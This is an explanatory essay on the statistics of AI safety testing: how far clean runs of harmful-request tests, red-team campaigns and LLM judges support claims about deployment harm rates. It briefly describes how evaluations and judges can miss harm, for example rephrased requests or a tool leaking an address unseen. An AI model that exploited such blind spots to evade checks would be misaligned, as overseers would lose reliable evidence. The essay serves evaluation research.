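# Whether a larger safety test suite gives more confidence that an AI system is safe in deployment

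## The inference from passed tests to safe deployment

Pre-deployment safety testing means giving an AI system a set of inputs before release and using its recorded responses to judge how it will behave once the public has it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes such results and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence. Anyone who relies on these results must infer the system's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in tests, and it is natural to think that a longer record of passed tests makes this inference safer.

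Suppose an online shop for household goods has built a customer-service assistant on a language model to answer questions about orders, look up accounts and issue refunds. Before launch, the developer sends it 500 harmful requests, such as how to make a toxic gas from two cleaning products, how to get another customer's home address, and how to claim a refund for goods that arrived intact. The assistant refuses all 500. The managers want more assurance, so the developer proposes expanding the test to 5,000 requests. Whether the extra 4,500 are worth running depends on what they contain and what the shop wants to claim.

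The shop wants to establish a *safety property*, a stated claim about the system's behaviour in use. Suppose the claim is that the assistant does harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The share of conversations in which a system does harm is its *harm rate*, which is defined only once someone has specified the population of conversations and the rule for counting harm. Each of the 500 requests is a *test case*, one input or scenario together with a rule for deciding whether the response passes. The *judge* applies that rule, and may be a person, a simple keyword match or, very often now, another language model. A run in which the judge records no harmful response is a *clean result*.

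A safety test's result also depends on the judge, the model that decides whether each response is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with twelve versions of its instructions. The harmful-response rate of one system, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from surface rewording, which alone changed the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the systems, compared with 13.4 when the structure and framing of the instructions also changed. So "no harmful responses in 500" means that a particular judge, with particular instructions, classified none of the 500 responses as harmful.

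The 500 requests come from some population of possible requests, the *test distribution*, even if that population is defined only by the habits of the people who wrote them. The customers' conversations come from another, the *deployment distribution*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

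### Two ways to enlarge the suite

The developer could reach 5,000 tests by writing 4,500 more requests like the first 500, which were single messages in English with the account tools switched off. Or the developer could repeat the original 500 in nine new settings, such as in Spanish, at the twentieth message of a long argument, inside an uploaded receipt, or with the tools switched on. Language, length of interaction, format and tool access are *evaluation dimensions*, conditions that a tester can vary from one case to another. Only the second plan tests new conditions, but if every test passes, the developer can report 5,000 passed tests under either plan.

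Repeating the same test can be useful because a language model samples its answers, so it can refuse a request forty times and comply on the forty-first. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) distinguishes breadth, or performance across many tasks, from depth, or stability when the tester repeats or slightly alters one prompt, and argues that the usual evaluations neglect depth. However, repeating a prompt in English does not show how the model would respond in Spanish.

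### Four steps from test to use

For the clean run to support the claim about customers, four things have to hold:

1. The cases represent the test distribution.
2. The test distribution represents the deployment distribution.
3. The causes that produced the refusals in the tests work the same way in use.
4. The score means the same thing in both places.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide the reasoning from benchmark scores into similar steps. They adapt these steps from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, and use his comparison to a bridge with several spans. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail even though the other steps hold.

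A larger sample helps with the first step of the inference. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the first supports a conclusion about the second if the system was not fitted to the test cases, the cases are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A larger suite helps only with the last condition. If the other two hold, passing 5,000 tests without a failure instead of 500 lowers the 95% upper bound on the harm rate from about 6 in 1,000 to about 6 in 10,000, which meets the shop's target. If the engineers patched the assistant against the phrasings in the suite, testing 4,500 more of those phrasings adds no confidence.

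*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. As results come in, the tester updates an upper bound on the "missing mass", the remaining probability of meeting a failure that has not yet appeared, and stops once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The method controls the risk of stopping too early even though the stopping point isn't known in advance. However, the bound covers only the chance of new failures in the population that the tests sample.

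Whether that population resembles the shop's customers is a separate question, and Kaur has a short argument for why it matters. Let *Q* be the test distribution and *P* the deployment distribution. Suppose the system does harm only in some region *A* of possible inputs, where *Q*(*A*) is tiny and *P*(*A*) is close to one. Then the tests can come back clean even though nearly every real interaction does harm. Without an assumption that links *P* to *Q*, a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment. In the shop, *A* might be conversations with an attachment. If no test case includes an attachment, the tests will come back clean whether there are 500 of them or five million.

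Kaur measured how far test prompts differ from real use by comparing two widely used sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. As Kaur grants, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real queries came from ordinary use, while the test prompts imitate attackers and may closely resemble real attacks. Image classification offers a cleaner case. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test set of labelled photographs, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings carry over to new data better than scores do. This helps someone choosing between two models, but not someone who has promised a particular score in deployment.

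New test conditions can strengthen this inference, provided they are ones that customers will bring. For the assistant, the omission most likely to matter seems to be its tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a scenario to a bare language model in a few lines and ask what it would do. Treating the answers as evidence about an agent assumes that they carry over to the same model inside a *scaffold* (the software that feeds it information and turns its outputs into actions), and from one real situation to the next. The agent receives long, messy inputs instead of a tidy paragraph, chooses among many actions instead of two or three listed options, and sees the results of what it does. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open, but a developer who tests only the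 bare model and then ships the agent is assuming that the answers carry over.

Even if the tests resemble customers' requests, the assistant may have refused for a reason that does not hold up in use. It may have recognised harm, or it may have reacted to the blunt wording that the test writers favour. Both explanations predict the same refusals, whether there are 500 or 5,000. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe the general problem that when two accounts agree on everything observable and differ only about what lies behind it, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. A different kind of observation might. If the developer puts the request for toxic gas in polite, roundabout language, the two explanations predict different responses. This is why *Principles and Guidelines for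 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows an older tradition in treating generalisation as the causal question of whether a relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes.

A test can also be scored wrongly. Suppose the judge reads only the assistant's reply, "I'm sorry, I can't share that," but the account lookup has already copied the other customer's address into a confirmation e-mail. The judge records a pass even though the address has been disclosed. Adding another 4,500 transcripts or translating the tests into Spanish will not expose the fault if the same judge reads the transcripts in the same way.

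Measurement theory calls these worries *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and *external validity*, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and times other than those tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats both as properties of the claim someone draws from a test, not of the test itself, and requires stronger evidence as the claim moves further from what was measured. The shop's 500 passes are decent evidence about blunt requests in English, but poor evidence about how the system will behave with customers.

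### Three kinds of safety claim

"The assistant is safe" can mean at least three things. For each conversation, *h* is 1 if the assistant does harm and 0 otherwise.

The shop's target is for the mean of *h* over all conversations in deployment to be below 1 in 1,000. Checking this requires a sample with the same mix of conversations as real traffic. The 500 harmful requests are far from such a sample, because hardly any customer asks for toxic gas. They give a harm rate among attacks. To calculate the rate among all conversations, the developer also needs to know how often attacks occur and how often the assistant does harm when nobody is attacking it.

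A stronger promise is to limit the harm in the worst condition, so that the mean of *h* stays below the limit within every condition *c* on a stated list. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is in Vietnamese, and the assistant does harm in 5% of those and in no others. The overall rate is 1 in 2,000, so the shop has kept its promise about the average, even though its Vietnamese-speaking customers face a rate of 5%. A suite of 5,000 cases in the natural proportions would contain about 50 in Vietnamese. A suite of 100 cases, all in Vietnamese, would test that condition more thoroughly and be a fiftieth of the size.

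Such unevenness is common. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the mean safety score was 73.2%, yet even the best models had marked weaknesses in particular domains. *SAGE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an older family, Llama-2, which was the safest overall but did badly on misinformation. Models can also be weak along a dimension that the tester didn't think to vary. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), the 15 worst questions each drew high-risk errors from more than half of 34 models. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged over six ways of deploying the models. The weakness was tied to particular questions, so a tester who varied only the deployment set-up could easily have missed it.

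The third claim is "this never happens": *h* = 0 for every conversation the assistant could have. A low rate is a long way from that. If the *i*-th query has probability *p*ᵢ of producing the harm, the chance of at least one harm in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. With every *p*ᵢ at one in a million, a million conversations bring a 63% chance of at least one harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that pass for safe: in many cases harmful outputs are rare, but would occur at the scale of deployment. One failure refutes "never" and no finite number of passes proves it. The shop could perhaps get there by another route. If the lookup tool has no access to home addresses and no other source supplies them, the assistant cannot disclose one from the shop's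 records, and the evidence for that is the design of the software.

### The dispute over size

Some researchers expect larger suites to predict deployment better. To make test performance a reliable guide to behaviour in use, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) recommends a bigger and more diverse set of tasks, more people writing them, and scrutiny by outside experts. This is sensible, since every test writer has blind spots and twenty writers are unlikely to share all of them. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, fitted the upper tail of those probabilities, and used the fit to forecast risk at far larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

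Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough evaluation cannot remove the important limits of AI evaluations. They accept that a system which answers 60% of a standard question set will do about as well on other questions from that set, but argue that real tasks do not come from standard sets. Their best example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw, in which it succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then built a better scaffold around the same model, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. Testing ten times as many problems with the old scaffold would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

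That example seems decisive against relying on size alone. It doesn't count against the recommendation of Balesni and colleagues, who ask for diversity as well as size and consider some mismatch with deployment unavoidable. The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt. Size still matters, because 500 passed tests cannot support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 even for blunt requests in English, however realistic the tests are. The shop would do better to start with a few dozen cases in each setting that customers will bring, with the tools live and a person reading the logs as well as the replies. It can then add thousands more from a population that someone has checked against real conversations.

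## How much confidence each further passed test adds

Suppose the shop draws its test conversations independently and at random from the conversations that customers will have, and the judge scores every one correctly. Real suites fall short of this because many of their cases are near-copies of one another and few come from actual use. But the ideal case shows the most we can conclude from a count of passed tests.

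### The rule of three

If the assistant does harm in a share *p* of conversations, it passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To turn a clean run into an upper bound, the developer looks for the harm rate at which such a run would have been a surprise. By convention, a surprise is anything with a probability of 5% or less, so the bound is the value of *p* that solves

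(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above 3%.

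Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a system gives no harmful responses in the 520 tests, the exact upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A system at that bound would do harm about 5,700 times in a million conversations, and it would still have a one in twenty chance of passing all 520 tests.

Each further clean test lowers the bound by less than the one before. The shop's first 500 clean tests bring it to 0.6% and the next 500 to 0.3%, but halving it again takes another 1,000. The shop needs about 3,000 clean tests in all to reach its target of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

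The 95% means that a system with a harm rate above the bound had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing. Even a developer who claims to know nothing beforehand has to choose how to express that, and the choice affects the result. If the developer starts by treating every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the expected harm rate after 520 clean tests is 1 in 522, or about 1,900 harms in a million conversations. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, and gives about 960 after the same tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends using whatever real information is available.

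The same paper warns that a cautious bound can lead to a worse decision later. Suppose the shop must choose between the new assistant, which passed all 520 tests, and an older one that does harm in 0.4% of conversations. A manager who compares the new assistant's bound of 0.57% with the older one's 0.4% will keep the older one. Yet under either starting point above, the new assistant's expected rate of harm is less than half the older one's.

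*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism in the rule of three compounds when people combine several such estimates. Suppose the shop's traffic divides equally among ten topics and the developer runs 52 clean tests on each. The bound for each topic is 5.6%, and so is the average of the ten bounds. Pooling the same 520 tests puts the overall rate below 0.57%. The shop should report the ten bounds if it has promised something about every topic, and the single bound if its promise is about the average.

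### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

A bound shows which harm rates are still possible after a clean run, but not how much the run should change anyone's mind. To judge that, the developer needs to compare how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) require evidence to distinguish between a claim and its negation, because weak evidence could support either. They trace one measure of this to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War. Good divided the first probability by the second and took the logarithm.

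For a run of tests, let *p*ᵤ be the harm rate of an unsafe system and *p*ₛ the harm rate of a safe one. The first passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ and the second with probability (1 − *p*ₛ)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result:

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the system is unsafe are the old odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

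Clean tests add confidence only to the extent that the tester had reason to expect some harm. Suppose an "unsafe" shop assistant does harm in 1 conversation in 1,000 and a "safe" one in 1 in 2,000. After 500 clean tests, the likelihood ratio Λ (unsafe to safe) is 0.78, so a manager who began with even odds should be only 56% confident that the assistant is safe. After 5,000 clean tests, Λ is 0.08 and the manager's confidence rises to 92%. If the two rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, 500 clean tests would be enough to reach 92%.

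With only two possible failure rates, every passed test multiplies the odds that the system is safe by the same factor, so the five-thousandth test counts as much as the first. A real developer must consider many possible rates, and later tests then count for less. The early tests nearly rule out the high rates. The remaining unsafe rates are just above the shop's limit, where an unsafe system passes almost as often as a safe one.

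Kaur, whose paper dates from July 2026, solves the formula for the number of tests. If the safe rate is a fraction *r* of the unsafe rate and the tester wants the likelihood ratio to fall to τ, then

*n* ≈ −ln τ / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)].

The table gives Kaur's results for rival failure rates that differ by a factor of two. The last row uses the simpler requirement behind the rule of three, that a system with the stated failure rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

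| What a clean run should achieve | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 tests | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leave an unsafe system under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The row a developer needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1 to *L*. A regulator who puts *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs the hundredfold cut. That cut takes 915 tests at a harm rate of 1%, an ordinary number in practice, and about 92,000 at a harm rate of 0.01%. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A system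 with a harm rate of 0.01% would pass a suite of that size without a failure 81% of the time.

From this Kaur concludes that existing suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Kaur also argues that for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000 no feasible suite could even halve the odds, but this assumes a ceiling of 100,000 independent tests, which a developer with a larger budget could raise. The paper is a single-author preprint whose mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and its harm rates are assumptions. The results also depend on the factor of two. If a safe system would never do harm, the tenfold cut at a 1% rate takes 230 tests instead of 458. None of this changes the main pattern, which anyone can check with a calculator, that if the harm is ten times rarer, the same evidence takes ten times as many tests.

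Kaur also compares a clean run with a single failure. With 520 tests and rival harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% harm rate would fail about five of the 520 tests. For rare harms, a clean run still favours the lower rate, but a single failure favours the higher one. With rival rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run.

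### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The likelihood ratio can be calculated even if the tester doesn't work through a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system with probability *q*₁ and from a safe one with probability *q*₀. If *n* independent runs all fail to elicit harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an expert spends a week attacking the shop's assistant, changing tactics after every refusal, and would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If she fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. It would take about 4,400 clean results to get the same evidence from prompts that elicit harm 0.1% of the time from an unsafe system and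 0.05% of the time from a safe one.

Passing one random prompt adds little confidence because an unsafe system would almost always pass it too. A week in which the expert finds no harm adds much more, because an unsafe system would get through that week only one time in ten. The gap is wider for rarer harms. At an unsafe rate of 0.001%, the shop would need about 440,000 random prompts to match one such week, provided the expert could still find the harm nine times in ten.

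A high success rate alone does not make an attack informative. Suppose another expert would break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Five failed campaigns by this expert would provide 2.92 bits of evidence that a system is safe, less than a single failed campaign by the first expert. If the expert broke both kinds of system equally often, the failures would provide no evidence. Kaur concludes that laboratories' published attack success rates cannot show how much a failed attack is worth, because they leave out how often the attack succeeds against safe systems.

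The tester also has to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each one a reaction to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their results.

Kaur chose 0.9 and 0.1 to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured these values for an actual procedure. Estimating *q*₁ requires a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability, to show how often the procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

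An error in either number can undo most of the advantage. If the first expert would catch only half of unsafe systems, one failed week cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 1.8 instead of 9, and three failed weeks cut them by a factor of about 6 instead of more than 700. The argument for hiring the expert is therefore strong, but it depends on first testing her on a system that the developer knows to be unsafe.

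### Harms too rare to test for

Suppose the shop expects *N* conversations over the assistant's lifetime and wants to be confident that the expected number of harms is below one. By the rule of three, after *n* tests without a failure the harm rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which gives up to 3*N*/*n* expected harms. To bring that below one, the developer must run more than 3*N* tests. For a million conversations, that is more than three million tests.

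Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit runs for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but budgets for such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

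Engineers hoped to predict a program's reliability from the failures they had already found. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, then extends the curve to predict the final version's rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Software that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ to meet the aircraft target. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level. Just waiting for the twenty-third fault to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

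By their calculation, however, a system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing to meet the same target. The difficulty therefore depends on how much the system will be used relative to how much it can be tested. Software that steers an aircraft and widely used language models both get too much use for feasible testing to meet the target.

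Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out the same limit in 1993. Some later standards deal with it awkwardly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding class of software, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

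If we again treat every harm rate as equally likely before testing, then after *n* clean tests the probability that the next *n* conversations also pass without harm is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. So 5,000 clean tests give the shop about an even chance of getting through its next 5,000 conversations without harm. A developer with good reasons to expect a low harm rate can justify more confidence, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the tests.

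All these calculations record a test as a pass or a fail. Because a language model samples its answers, a tester can also learn how likely a query was to produce a harmful one. Two queries may both end in a refusal even though one had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a 1 in a billion chance. Both count as one pass, but Jones and colleagues used the difference in their forecasts.

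A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, with less computation, from the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method transforms the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fits a line to them, and extends the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

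The line corresponds to a power law. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, which would produce the harm about once in 2,400 attempts. The developer would have had a warning of this from the first 1,000 queries, even though the system almost certainly refused them all.

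Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

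This is progress on a problem the growth models could not solve. Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened, which Butler and Finelli could not do because they were extrapolating into a region where nobody would ever see a failure. But the comparison covered only sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line twice as far as that on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, though they note that a test set may be too small to reveal the shape of the extreme tail. Since each forecast relies on ten scores, a few unusual queries can shift it.

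The method assumes that test queries match real ones and that attackers do not change their approach in response to the model's answers. The expert in the earlier example would break the second assumption. A tester who samples whole answers also needs some harmful ones to fit a tail. When fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer after 100 samples each, Jones and colleagues raised the number of samples to 500.

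### When the judge may be blind

Every calculation so far assumes that the judge notices harm when it occurs. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) treats this as uncertain. It analyses a safety argument with two "legs", one from testing and the other from formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification. If the judge is sound, a system with failure probability *s* passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The paper pessimistically assumes that an unsound judge always passes the system.

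In one plausible example from Littlewood and Wright, adding a successful verification to a successful test run cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. Under other assumptions, adding a fully successful verification *lowered* overall confidence. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts assess real systems.

Their assumption about the judge is enough to produce a similar reversal with testing alone. Suppose the shop's developer is 60% confident that the assistant is safe. A safe assistant does harm in 0.1% of conversations and an unsafe one in 5%. There is also a 20% chance, independent of whether the assistant is safe, that the judge detects nothing. A clean run of *n* tests can then come about in two ways: the judge is blind, or the judge works and no harm occurred. Its probability is

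0.2 + 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ if the assistant is safe, and
0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ if it is unsafe.

For 100 tests, these are 0.924 and 0.205. Bayes' rule gives (0.6 × 0.924)/(0.6 × 0.924 + 0.4 × 0.205), which is about 0.87. The same calculation for longer runs gives the figures below.

| Clean tests | Probability that the assistant is safe | Probability that the judge detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
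| 100 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Confidence peaks at around 110 tests and then declines towards its starting value of 0.60. The first hundred passes help because an unsafe assistant, with a 5% harm rate, would almost certainly have failed some of those tests if the judge worked. Further passes add little evidence against that harm rate. But even a safe assistant should do harm about twice in 2,000 conversations and five times in 5,000, and a working judge would probably catch it. As the run gets longer, a judge that cannot detect harm becomes the best explanation for a perfect record, and passes from such a judge carry no information about the assistant. If the shop in this example had expanded its suite from 500 to 5,000 tests and the assistant had passed them all, the shop's confidence should have dropped from 0.84 to 0.61.

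Further clean tests lower confidence only if a safe assistant does some harm that a working judge would record. If it never did any, clean tests still could not raise confidence above 0.88, because there is a 20% chance that the judge is blind, which gives an unsafe assistant at least a 20% chance of a clean run of any length. This ceiling assumes independence, and would be lower if an unsafe assistant were more likely than a safe one to do harm that the judge cannot detect.

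Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the soundness of the judge as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The developer can easily test for total blindness by planting a transcript that contains an obvious harm among the others. If the judge flags it, the judge is not totally blind, and confidence after the first 100 clean tests rises from 0.87 to above 0.99. No number of further clean tests could have produced that gain.

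A judge that misses only some kinds of harm takes more work to detect. It may catch every harmful sentence in a reply and still miss the address in the confirmation e-mail, so the planted transcripts have to include every kind of harm that matters. They also have to be updated when the product changes. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a judge that performed well on the previous version of a system, before the requirements changed slightly, and conclude that its good record is no evidence about the requirements that changed. If the shop's assistant could not issue refunds last year and can now, a judge that did well last year may still be unable to recognise a fraudulent refund.

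## What more cases and more dimensions each do to measurement error

Test writers who need 5,000 requests will probably write a few dozen templates, such as "Where does the customer who ordered the [product] live?", and have a script fill in the gaps. If the shop's assistant refuses the question about a kettle, it will probably refuse the one about a toaster too. The calculations for clean runs treated every test as independent, so they overstate what the developer has learned from a suite built this way.

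### Effective sample size

Statisticians call a group of related tests, such as all the versions of one template, a *cluster*. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, the results for two versions of one template are no more alike than the results for two requests picked at random. If ρ is 1, all versions of a template have the same result.

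Suppose a template has *m* versions and each result has variance σ². The variance of their sum contains *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by *m*² gives the variance of the template's average score:

(σ²/*m*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For independent tests it would be just σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. A confidence interval widens by its square root, so a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22.5% wider, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Dividing the number of tests, *n*, by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information about the average:

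*n*_eff = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

A suite with *k* templates and *m* versions of each has *n* = *km* tests. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction for the effective sample size by *m* gives *k*/[1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)ρ]. As *m* grows, 1/*m* approaches zero and the effective sample size approaches *k*/ρ. The suite is therefore never worth more than *k*/ρ independent tests, however many versions the script produces.

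If ρ = 0.1, a suite of 50 templates with 1,000 versions each has 50,000 cases, a design effect of 100.9 and an effective sample size of about 496, just under the maximum of 500 for 50 templates. A suite of 100 templates with 10 versions each has 1,000 cases, a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 526. The smaller suite therefore gives a slightly more precise average with a fiftieth as many model calls.

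When ρ = 0.1, versions of a single template can never give as much information as ten independent tests, no matter how many are run. Matching nine independent tests takes 81 versions, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula to show that the number required grows without limit as the target approaches 1/ρ.

Measured correlations vary a great deal. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 responses per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. Its 2,400 responses therefore gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) used Anthropic's models to compare standard errors that account for clusters with standard errors that ignore them. The ratio of the first to the second was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with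 many questions about each passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage. On MGSM, which presents 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. The design effect is the square of this ratio, about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions in MGSM gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

The shop's developer would struggle to calculate ρ after a run with no failures, because every score is the same and there is no variance to divide. The developer would have to estimate it from other data, such as the scores of an earlier version of the assistant that failed more often, or the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues used in their forecasts.

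Pooling harmful and harmless transcripts can also distort the estimated correlation among repeated verdicts by one judge. A perfectly accurate judge's verdicts will look highly redundant, because it always flags the harmful transcripts and clears the harmless ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids a similar mistake by calculating the design effect separately for correct and incorrect responses. In the pooled data, two of its models seemed to have much higher correlations than the rest, but the difference disappeared once the calculation separated the two groups.

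### Why the formula is unreliable for rare harms

Effective sample size approximates the variance of an average. Kaur treats it as only a first approximation for clean runs, because the probability of a clean run depends on exactly how harm is spread across the templates. The correlation ρ summarises that spread in a single number, so it omits some of the detail that affects this probability.

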